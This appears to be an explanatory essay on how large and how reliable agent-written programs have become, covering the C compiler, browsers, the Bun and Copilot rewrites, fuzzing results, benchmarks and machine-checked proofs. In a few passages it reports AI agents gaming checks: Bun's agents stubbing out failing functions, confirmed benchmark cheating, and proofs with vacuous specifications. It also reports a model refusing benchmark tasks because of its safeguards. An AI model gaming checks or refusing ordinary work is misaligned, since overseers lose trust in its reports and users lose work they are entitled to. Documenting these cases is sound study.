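Many programmers think agents became able to take on much harder work in November 2025. *November Inflection* (2026) mostly credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, used with the company's harness, Claude Code. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, also calls that month an inflection point, but he writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that opinions about which model was best depended "mostly on vibes".

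Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, has firmer evidence because he gave successive Claude models the same task, writing a compiler for the programming language C. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. In February 2026 its successor, Opus 4.6, produced one that could compile Linux.

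### The C compiler

Carlini's harness was a script of a few lines that started Claude with a fixed prompt and restarted it whenever it stopped. The prompt contained a description of the problem and instructions to break it into small pieces, keep track of the work and continue until the result was perfect. Sixteen agents ran like this at once. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes in files that later agents could read.

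No agent was in charge of the others. Each one usually chose the next most obvious problem and reserved it by creating a text file with the task's name, such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents tried to reserve the same task, the system that held the shared code forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it combined its changes with everyone else's, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. Carlini also gave some agents permanent jobs. For example, one merged duplicate code, and another criticized the design and reorganized the program.

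Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He collected compiler test suites and wrote scripts that used the new compiler to build existing open-source programs. When he noticed Claude making a certain kind of mistake, he designed new tests for it. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared code. Claude would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got a different random sample, so together the agents still covered everything.

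The agents also had GCC, the established compiler in which Csmith had found bugs, as a reference. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel is a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, at least one of the files compiled with Claude's compiler was at fault, and the script could switch some of those to GCC and try again. If one of 1,000 files was faulty, halving the number of suspect files each time would find it in about ten rounds. Because the random selections differed, the agents could work on different bugs.

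In two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in the programming language Rust. It could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the video program FFmpeg, several databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

The agents produced 140 million tokens of output, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. If a line takes about ten tokens, less than 1% of the output ended up in the program. The rest must have been things like reasoning, commands, notes and code that the agents later replaced. Codex and AlphaCode had no chance to revise their code like this.

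Carlini admits several limits:

- One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for that stage.
- The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- The compiler fails on some projects, so it cannot simply replace an ordinary one.
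- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

He tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking code that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Whether the agents worked alone depends on what counts as help. Carlini's initial description asked for a compiler written from scratch, compatible with GCC and able to compile Linux. It specified parts of the design, such as an internal form of the code that would allow several rounds of optimization, but didn't explain how to build them. The rest of his contribution was the harness, the tests and the scheme for using GCC. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader who pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning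 tests and find a way around the kernel problem. That is a fair objection to calling the project autonomous, because only an expert could have done this work, but the agents wrote the compiler itself.

Other readers objected that Claude had seen existing compilers in training, as it surely had, and as human compiler writers have too. The agents had no internet access, and GCC is written mostly in C and C++, so they could not have copied long passages of its code into a Rust program. But they could have remembered how GCC works, and a compiler for an unfamiliar language would better test whether they needed that knowledge.

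### Two web browsers

A browser turns a web page's code into text, boxes and pictures in the right places. Building one suits coding agents because public standards describe the task in great detail and anyone can see how well the result works. In January 2026, two projects tried to build one in very different ways.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used the task to study how large groups of agents can work together. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company first gave all agents equal status and let them reserve tasks in a shared file. The agents held on to tasks for too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents achieved only as much as two or three. A version without reservations was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Carlini's similar scheme worked with 16 agents, perhaps because his tests gave each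 agent an obvious next problem.

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could appoint other planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without considering the rest of the project. At the end of every cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. In about a week, agents working this way wrote over a million lines of a browser called FastRender. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer behind the browser.

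FastRender is better evidence than the compiler on the question of human help, because once a run had begun, nobody could steer the agents and Lin could only stop them. Beforehand, he gave them instructions, copies of the official web standards, and reference images to check their screenshots against. He could still improve the harness between runs, but a judge who allows preparation would probably allow that too.

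FastRender is weaker on libraries. Lin had not told the agents how much to write themselves, and they chose nearly all the libraries. One library, Taffy, calculates the positions of boxes in two common types of page layout, a central part of what a browser does. Another agent imported an existing engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because the agents writing FastRender's own engine had not finished it. Lin conceded that the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts themselves.

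The browser was also far from finished. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as writing that it "kind of works". In Lin's demonstration, it displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably, with JavaScript switched off. In his first review, which Conffab (2026) reposted under the same title as Lin's article, Willison mentions a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon near Google's search button. Lin never intended FastRender to be a usable product.

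The publicity around FastRender annoyed a programmer with the username embedding-shape, who set out to build a browser with just one agent, OpenAI's Codex (the coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name). *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* describes the project. The rules were a three-day limit and no third-party Rust libraries, though the browser could use what comes with the operating system, for example to draw letters. It came to about 20,000 lines, of which some 14,000 were the browser itself, including Linux support, and the rest adapted it to Windows and macOS.

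When Willison opened his own blog in this browser, everything was in the right place except for one missing picture. He had expected a browser to take millions of lines and an elaborate harness. He puts the final size of FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times the length of this browser, but FastRender certainly did not display pages better in proportion to its length. It probably covers more of the web standards, but some of the extra length must be code that a better-organized project would not need. The length of these programs is therefore a poor measure of how much agents have improved, and Carlini's repeated task is a better one.

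The smaller browser had more human help, however. According to embedding-shape, the agent worked from a file of project requirements and a file of general instructions that the programmer reuses elsewhere. The programmer also guided the agent over the three days, and Willison credits "a talented engineer" as well as the agent.

### Rewrites of programs in use

Since May 2026 the best-documented large projects have been translations of existing programs into another programming language. Software companies used to avoid such rewrites because they take a long time and add nothing that customers can see. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics, and lists recent rewrites at five companies. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that the new model helped Anthropic's engineers complete migrations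 that would otherwise have been infeasible.

One of the five is Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when the company bought Bun in December 2025. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and many of its bugs came from memory mistakes that Rust can prevent. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May.

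Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says this stage took about two days, and none of the code worked at the end of it.

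The agents spent the rest of the time making the new version work. Up to 64 agents fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler. They then got each of Bun's commands to run, and finally fixed whatever failed in Bun's existing test suite. The suite has over 60,000 tests, which make up to 1.4 million checks. The tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and by 14 May the whole suite passed. Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

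Such checks were necessary because, when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped within hours. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the work, read the output and had Claude adjust the process when something went wrong. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, attributes 88 of the 6,778 saved changes to Sumner's own computer, including decisions about the program's structure.

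The new version has about 780,000 lines and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Claude Code has included it since 17 June, and Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code. As a result, millions of devices were running code that agents had translated, though the translation had introduced some bugs.

GitHub's rewrite was slightly larger. It replaced the harness of the Copilot agents, which manages their sessions and tools, with an 800,000-line program (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The work took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in AI fees, and agents wrote most of the code (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). GitHub replaced the old program in 128 batches of changes and kept releasing new versions throughout (InfoQ, 2026, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime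 to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*).

GitHub advertised this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović calls that description true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's own wording, "primarily by a single developer". The reviewers cannot have checked everything closely, since the batches averaged over 6,000 lines and, as Jovanović notes, no human read the whole program.

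These two projects show that agents can keep several hundred thousand lines consistent enough for daily use. They are weak evidence on the natural-language clause, because the old code already determined what each program should do and how to divide it into parts. For Bun, Sumner wanted a translation so close that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one.

### New applications

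Agents have also started large new programs. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes a set of free replacements for commercial software such as Microsoft Office and Adobe's design programs. A small team began the first seven with coding agents around 1 October 2026. Six weeks later, Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch found that the seven programs averaged about half a million lines each, including tests, and that the two largest had about 900,000. The programs also averaged about 300 contributors each by then, a number that popular projects from before the AI era took about three years to reach. With so many people involved, a judge could not tell how much the agents had done by themselves.

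The program DrawSolve is closer to the coding item's other route, conversation with a non-expert. It works out the physics of a problem from a sketch and a plain-language description. Its author had designed hardware for over 20 years but had mainly programmed small calculators for his own use. Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026) reports that he and his agents produced more than 300,000 lines in five months. That total includes tests about three quarters as long as the product, so the product itself has at least 170,000 lines.

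DrawSolve's author knew far more about physics than about software, so he roughly fits Marcus's description of a "non-expert user". But he had to correct the agents constantly on the new and central parts of the program. He also worked 100 hours a week for five months, which is more than 50 ordinary working weeks, while Marcus and Brundage suggest ten. A program of 10,000 lines would take him far less time, but the corrections might still be too technical for a user with no programming experience.

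Some large programs began in a similar way and later passed to professionals. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a business system that an agent helped to build. The first version had about 241,000 lines when a company took it over in July 2026. Five developers then extended it to 406,000 lines, of which 182,000 are tests. If a judge excluded the tests, the remaining 224,000 or so lines would still be more than 20 times as many as the coding item requires.

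### Which clauses the programs satisfy

The table applies the readings discussed earlier to the five best-documented projects. It leaves out whether the programs have bugs.

| Project | Length in lines | Instructions | Libraries | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender (January 2026) | Over 1 million: satisfied | Written instructions and public standards: satisfied | Libraries for some central functions: doubtful | Preparation, but no steering during a run: satisfied |
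| One-agent browser (January 2026) | 20,000: satisfied | A requirements file and an engineer's guidance: partly satisfied | Only what the operating system provides: satisfied | An engineer guided the agent: doubtful |
| C compiler (February 2026) | 100,000: satisfied | A description, an expert's tests and GCC: satisfied only on a lenient reading | Rust's standard library only, though it relies on GCC's tools for some steps: satisfied | An expert kept improving the tests: doubtful |
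| Bun (May 2026) | About 780,000: satisfied | The old program's code: not satisfied | Large C and C++ libraries, as in the old version: doubtful | An engineer supervised and made some changes: doubtful |
| Copilot runtime (September 2026) | Over 800,000: satisfied | The old program's code: not satisfied | Unclear | One engineer for 14.5 weeks, plus reviewers: doubtful |

These programs are clearly longer than 10,000 lines, even without comments and blank lines. A line count in *AI and Rust triggers*, a discussion on a forum for users of the FreeBSD operating system, gives 929,213 physical lines for Bun's Rust code, or 732,281 without comments and blank lines. If the one-agent browser has the same proportion of comments and blank lines, it has nearly 16,000 lines of code.

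At least two of the programs also clearly meet the library clause. The C compiler and the one-agent browser use only libraries that come with the language or the operating system, so neither is other people's code glued together. The compiler relies on GCC for work it cannot do itself, but the agents still wrote its 100,000 lines.

Instructions are harder to separate from human help. Agents can work from ordinary language, and FastRender's did so for a week without guidance, but the browser they built was unfinished and relied on libraries. The agents that produced software fit for daily use had an existing program to translate and engineers who corrected the process when it went wrong. Bun's agents also had a huge test suite. On a strict reading, none of the five projects meets all four conditions.

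Agents may still need an expert for programs of 100,000 lines or more, but the coding item requires a much smaller program, and most of Carlini's interventions dealt with problems caused by size, such as agents overwriting one another's work. Opus 4.6 is also an old model now, and GPT-6 Astra completed most of the smaller Zero2Repo tasks without help.

Money is not the obstacle either. The compiler cost about 20 cents per line, Bun 21 cents and the Copilot runtime 15 cents. At 20 cents per line, 10,000 lines would cost $2,000, so nearly all of the $1 million budget that Marcus and Brundage suggest would be left for tests, repairs and repeated attempts.

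## How many bugs agent-written programs contain

Coding agents can produce enough code for the coding item at low cost, but outsiders have found bugs in their best-known work. Agents can remove many of these bugs if they have a reliable way to detect them, and bugs are easier to detect reliably in a compiler than in most software.

### The C compiler

Carlini's C compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but it did worse on randomly generated programs. In tests reported on the project's GitHub page, it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by the fuzzer Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by another fuzzer, YARPGen. John Regehr (2026), whose research group created both fuzzers, then tested the compiler on a much larger scale.

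Each YARPGen program prints a number that YARPGen can work out in advance, so a different number means the compiler has made a mistake. Whenever Regehr found a mistake, he used another tool to shorten the program to a few lines that still triggered it. He gave those lines to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and asked it to repair the compiler and add a test for the bug. After 11 repairs, the compiler handled about 200,000 new YARPGen programs overnight without mistranslating any.

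One of the shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. A computer can read the same 32 bits either as a number from zero to about 4.3 billion or as one between about −2.1 and 2.1 billion. The bits for 3,357,492,005 mean −937,475,291 in the second format, and dividing that by 3 gives the wrong answer. This failure probably comes from one of the 11 bugs, in which the compiler's division code treated such large numbers as if they fit the second format.

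Judging by Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs concern the size or sign of whole numbers. The other could make a program take the wrong branch of an "if" statement. Regehr compares the bugs to mistakes people would make if they wrote a C compiler without reading the standard carefully, and he does not think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC. A judge could easily rule on these bugs, because each program has only one correct output.

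Csmith and YARPGen generate valid programs, so they don't test how the compiler handles invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an experienced compiler writer, found that this is a major weakness of Claude's compiler. It misses many errors that a C compiler has to report, such as an attempt to do arithmetic on a whole record instead of on a number inside it, or two variables with the same name in the same place. Shape of Code suggests that Claude learned mostly from code that compiles, which contains no such errors. The C standard has 80 clauses with rules of this kind, and there is a free set of tests for them, so an agent could probably fix much of this too.

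The review also found that, in a few trials, an optimization meant to stop a program from calculating the same thing twice had no effect. The resulting programs still print the right answers, so comparing outputs would never reveal the problem. It might not count as a bug, since a slow program can still be correct.

Reviewers gave fairly similar assessments of the code's quality. Shape of Code called it surprisingly well organized after a few hours' reading. Chris Lattner created LLVM, one of the compilers that Claude's resembles. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he compared the code to the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. But he thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests, and concluded that the compiler would not work well beyond its test suite.

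Regehr's experiment, published two weeks later, partly answers Lattner's concern. The compiler needed only 11 repairs to handle hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar programs, though Regehr had thought it quite possible that its design would make it useless outside its original tests. The concern still applies to the parts of C that the fuzzers do not use, where Regehr also expects more bugs.

### How far testing and repair can go

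Regehr found all 11 bugs with YARPGen. He then ran Csmith overnight on the repaired compiler, and it too found no mistranslations in about 200,000 programs. Csmith had not been used in the repairs, so this is good evidence that Codex had fixed the causes of the failures and not just the examples it saw. The failure rate was about one in seven before the repairs. This result puts it below about one in 67,000 at 95% confidence, for the kind of programs Csmith generates.

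The failure rate can fall much faster than the number of bugs, because random testing first finds the bugs that cause failures most often. The 11 repairs might therefore have removed nearly all the failures but left most of the bugs.

The only guidance Regehr gave Codex was the shortened programs and two good compilers, GCC and LLVM, for comparison. With one exception, Codex's repairs did not make the compiler worse. Regehr had half expected clumsy repairs that would, as happened when Carlini's agents kept breaking working code. His own work consisted of running the fuzzers and shortening the programs that failed, and a harness could do most of it.

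The exception shows why an expert may still be needed. One of the shortened programs contained undefined behaviour, so the C standard did not define what it should print, and the compiler's handling of it was not a bug. Codex tried to fix the compiler anyway and went badly wrong. Regehr easily recognized the problem and discarded its work. An agent working alone might have kept the change and added a bug to correct code.

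False alarms can be more common than real bugs. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes tests of XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, on Google's TPU chips. Most of the early alarms came from the tests themselves. Some inputs were invalid for the function under test, such as a negative number for a square root, and some differences in the results were harmless rounding. Eliminating these false alarms took the engineers as much work as the fuzzers, the programs that generate the test inputs. They consider even 5% false alarms too many, because people who spend hours on a nonexistent bug soon stop reading the reports.

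Agents were very good at finding bugs in XLA and producing verified fixes, but left to themselves, they concentrated on crashes, which are easy to detect, instead of silent wrong answers. This matters for the coding item because a user may rely on a wrong answer for years but can see a crash. *XLA from the Trenches* also reports that bugs that are easy to find can take up all the time people have to review fixes.

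Fixing bugs through testing therefore requires a source of right answers. Regehr had YARPGen's predictions and two mature compilers. An agent that writes a booking system from a new specification has only the specification. If it misreads "next Friday" as the Friday of this week, it will write both the program and the test that way, and the test will pass. A second agent could write the tests without seeing the code, but it might misread the specification in the same way.

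### Whole programs scored by hidden tests

Benchmarks can measure correctness on many programs instead of one. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source command-line programs, ranging from small utilities to FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent has up to six hours and a thousand steps, without internet access.

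The hidden tests also come from an AI agent, which explored each original program and its source code. A test counts only if the original program passes it and a dummy program fails it. There are 248,853 tests in all, with a median of 770 per program, according to *SpecFirst* (2026).

A program is "resolved" if it passes every test and "almost resolved" if it passes at least 95%. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested had resolved any program. *ProgramBench original results* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 first, with 3% almost resolved. Later in the year, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave the model in its title a score of 7% (14 of the 200 programs), third among 66 models.

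AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026) lists a score of 87.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which is probably the average share of tests that its programs passed. If so, the model passes about seven tests in eight but gets only one program in 14 completely right. The 87.6% score is useful for measuring progress, but a program that fails an eighth of its tests is not bug-free.

The 7% could understate what AI can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the earlier Fable 5 did none of the ProgramBench tasks itself, because its safeguards made it refuse them or pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards may also have affected Fable 5.1. The agents also have to discover some of each program's behaviour themselves, because the documentation is incomplete. Vetto reports that four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to run the original program and see what it did. The coding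 item allows a full specification, and GPT-6 Astra solved most of the Zero2Repo tasks when it had one.

If a program must pass every test, a mistake in a single test can also make it fail. Suppose one test in 1,000 is unfair, perhaps because its result depends on the computer that runs it. A set of 770 tests then has about a 46% chance (0.999⁷⁷⁰) of containing no unfair test, so more than half of perfect programs would fail. Such mistakes are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another popular benchmark, are broken. Vetto found repeated tests and weaknesses that an agent could exploit in ProgramBench itself. A judge should therefore examine each failure before counting it as a bug.

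But even the resolved programs may have bugs. *SpecFirst* puts the tests' average line coverage at 79.7%, so on average about a fifth of an original program's lines never run during testing. A program that passed 770 random tests of normal use could still fail up to about 0.4% of the time. The 14 resolved programs may also be short. The benchmark classes 28 of its 200 programs as easy, so all 14 could be among those.

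### Solutions that pass tests and still fall short

Several benchmarks judge the same solutions by an easier and a harder standard. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on adding features and fixing bugs in 12 open-source projects, with instructions that read like messages between colleagues. A solution is "basic" if it passes the correctness tests and "tasteful" if it also meets several quality measures, which reflect how the project's developers normally write code.

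On 100 tasks, Snorkel AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 produced working ("basic") solutions 61.8% of the time and solutions that also met the project's own standards ("tasteful") 39.3% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working solutions therefore fell short of those standards. A developer might reasonably reject them, but most of their shortcomings are probably not bugs. The coding item does not require elegant code, so a judge should not count inelegance against the AI.

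A security fault, such as letting strangers read private data, is a bug by any sensible definition. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) tested the model of that name on 200 tasks that required it to fix a real vulnerability. The model produced a working program in 59.8% of the tasks and a secure one in 19.0%, so at least two thirds of its working programs failed the security tests.

Newer models do better on this benchmark. Endor Labs, the security company that runs it, reports in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also looks for cheating that the test results alone would not reveal, and it confirmed 38 cases by Claude Opus 5, 17 by Claude Fable 5.1 and none by GPT-6 Astra.

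| Reported by | Model | Easier standard | Harder standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnotherWrapper and Vals AI (ProgramBench) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.6% of tests passed, probably on average | 7% of programs passed every test |
| Snorkel AI (Senior SWE-Bench) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% passed the tests | 39.3% also met the quality measures |
| Compagna | Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% worked | 19.0% were secure |

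In another comparison, by Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting solved 69% of tasks by the "core" standard but only 16% by the "strict" one. These percentages show how much a verdict on the coding item could depend on the standard the judges choose. They come from different tasks, so they do not show which kind of fault is most common.

### Users who cannot read code

The coding item also lets the AI work from a conversation with a non-expert user, which is harder to study because every conversation is different. The closest benchmark is Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), in which the AI must build complete web applications, each from less than a page of non-technical English that such a user might write. One application is a social network called Zeeter, where people post short messages and follow each other.

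Each application has to pass 20 to 60 tests. Another AI agent opens the application in a browser and clicks through it as a person would, for example signing up, posting a message and checking that followers can see it. The application passes a test only if every step succeeds. If a step fails, a second model examines the screenshots and other records to check whether the application or the testing agent was at fault.

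On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, passing an average of 83.52% of tests per application, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.88%. At the top score, an application with 40 tests would fail six or seven, although one bug can cause several failures. Vals AI concludes that no model consistently builds applications that pass every test. This is direct evidence that models do not yet meet the "reliably" requirement, and these tasks may be easier than the coding item because the applications have no minimum length.

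However, the agents may have stopped too early. They could work for up to five hours, but Fable 5.2 took about 41 minutes on average, at a cost of $22 per application. Vals AI found that many models submitted an application with plenty of steps left, while the best kept testing until their application worked. A harness that sent the agent back to look for more faults would probably improve the scores. The budget of the 2027 bet would cover hundreds of attempts at $22 each.

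The descriptions are also clearer than a real beginner's would be, because product managers and engineers reviewed each one several times. Even DrawSolve's author often had to correct his agents, and a user without his technical background might not have noticed their mistakes.

Someone who cannot read code can still find many bugs by using the program. The owner of a small shop could enter last month's sales and compare the totals with the old accounts, or ask another AI to test the program. Vals AI's testing agent follows instructions in ordinary language and costs about $2 per application. The difficulty is knowing what to test. Professional engineers checked each of Vals AI's tests three times, whereas a shop owner might never think to test a refund on a sale from the previous tax year.

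Security faults are much harder for such a user to notice because nothing looks wrong. Suppose a dentist asks an agent for a booking website where patients log in to see their own appointments. The address of each page ends in the patient's number, and anyone who changes the number can read another patient's record. The dentist could use the site every day without discovering this. If the agent says it has checked the site's security, the dentist cannot tell whether the check was any good.

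A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a program has no bugs. A judge who chooses the conversation route should let a non-expert give the instructions but have experts search for bugs.

### Comparison with human programmers

Shape of Code counted 106,000 lines in the C compiler. Regehr's 11 bugs come to about 0.1 per thousand lines, far below the usual human figures of one to four and close to the best of the Praxis projects. This comparison makes the compiler look better than it should, because human figures usually include every kind of bug found, while Regehr counted only the mistranslations that one fuzzer exposed. Counting the missing error reports alone would raise the density. The Praxis programs had also already been in use.

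Running the same tool on compilers that people wrote gives a fairer comparison. Besides the hundreds of bugs that Yang, Chen and colleagues found in GCC and LLVM, another team had reported 1,602 bugs in the two compilers, of which 1,007 had been fixed, according to *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, a discussion among LLVM's developers. GCC and LLVM therefore had many more known bugs than Claude's compiler, but they are also much larger and people have searched them for much longer. Claude's compiler failed on far simpler code, whereas Regehr says that most of the bugs that random testing finds in compilers like GCC and LLVM are in their optimizers, which do much more than Claude's to make programs fast.

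A comparison with mature compilers also does not account for the time available. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to write CIL, a tool that reads and analyses C code, in two weeks but was still fixing bugs in it a year later. Claude's agents wrote a whole compiler in two weeks, and Regehr thinks many programmers could not write one as capable in six months. Nobody has given a human team the same task and two weeks to do it, but the resulting compiler would surely have had bugs too.

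At 11 bugs per 106,000 lines, a program of 10,000 lines would have one such bug on average. If the bugs were spread at random, about 35% of programs that long would have none. That is much better than the median human project would achieve, and the density describes the compiler before Codex repaired it. But the density leaves out every bug that YARPGen could not find, so the true chance of a bug-free program was lower, and even 35% would be far too low for "reliably".

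## Programs that AI has delivered with machine-checked proofs

Testing can reduce the number of bugs in a program, but only a proof can show that none are left. Agents can now write programs with such proofs, but most of these programs are far shorter than 10,000 lines, and people have found bugs in the code around the proved parts.

### How an agent proves a program correct

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. An agent could write it in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant:

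```
def insertInOrder (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys
               else y :: insertInOrder x ys

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => insertInOrder x (sort xs)
```

The program sets the first number aside, sorts the others in the same way, and then puts that number back in front of the first one that is not smaller. The formal specification is a theorem about the program:

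```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

In words, for every list, no number in the output is larger than a later one, and the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

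To prove the theorem, the agent shows that inserting a number into a sorted list gives another sorted list with just that number added. An empty list is already sorted. If the program can sort any list of n numbers, it can also sort n + 1, by setting one aside, sorting the rest and inserting the one it set aside, so it can sort lists of every length. Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, goes through each step. If a step does not follow, Lean reports an error and the agent tries again. The agent can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so a judge has to make sure that no "sorry" remains.

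ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a more realistic example, a program for unpacking files in the Zstandard compression format. One of its functions builds a table for decoding the data. The official description of the format gives three sample tables to test against, but language models proved four properties of every table the function can build, including that it has the right size. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the monthly quota of a $20 subscription, but the models had to change the function to make the proof easier.

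### What a judge still has to trust

As with seL4, a program with a valid proof can still fail because of a fault in the specification, the compiler or the hardware. The proof checker's kernel may also accept a bad proof. Many people use the same kernel, compiler and hardware, so somebody will probably notice a fault in them eventually. Each new program needs its own specification, so the specification is the most likely place for a mistake.

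An agent can even get a proof accepted without a useful specification. In Dafny, another language for verified programs, a clause starting with "ensures" states what a function must achieve. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval problems by way of Dafny, using a method from earlier research. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no "ensures" clause, so Dafny had checked such things as whether they always finish, but not whether they give the right answer. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to the separate specification. A clause can be useful without such a reference, so the share with a useful clause may be a little higher, but at most 5.3% had any clause.

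Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every proof to refer to the specification. Even so, 11% of its proved programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% on another. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. The function can then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still have a valid proof.

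The problem is smaller for a translation, because the new version only has to do what the old one did. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. Software checked each translation against one general definition of correctness, so people spent about two days on the project, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. But the coding item starts from ordinary language, so there is no old version to compare the new code with.

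### Scores on benchmarks

*P³* (2026) compares benchmarks that leave different amounts of the work to the AI. In some, the AI is given the program and its formal specification and has to write only the proof. In others it has to write the program too, and in the hardest it is given only a description in ordinary language.

Scores are highest when the AI writes only the proof. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) completed the proofs of 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, an older collection. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) set a harder test with 159 Rust programs, which it translated into Lean automatically. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of them correct, and GPT-6 Sol proved 18.9%. Opus proved 89.2% of the simpler programs but only 50.0% of the larger ones, which average 289 lines. Much of the work went into loops, where the agent has to find a fact that stays true on every pass.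 The largest tenth of the theorems took nearly half of all the proof steps.

AutoSpec's proofs also miss some real bugs. To make the mathematics easier, Li and Wang usually replaced the computer's numbers, which have limited size and precision, with ideal ones. A proof about ideal numbers cannot detect a total that grows too large for 32 bits. This omission is significant because 10 of the 11 bugs that Regehr found in Claude's C compiler concerned the size or sign of whole numbers.

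In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had AI write both the programs and the proofs. They took 43 existing projects, set the names and types of their functions, and wrote 2,705 formal specifications for them. One specification, for a program that manages bank accounts, requires every newly created account to have a balance of zero. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting satisfied 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. The specifications it missed often depended on facts about the whole program that it had to discover and prove first.

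Agents could also submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy. While Ye and colleagues were preparing the benchmark, such proofs exposed several errors that their review had missed.

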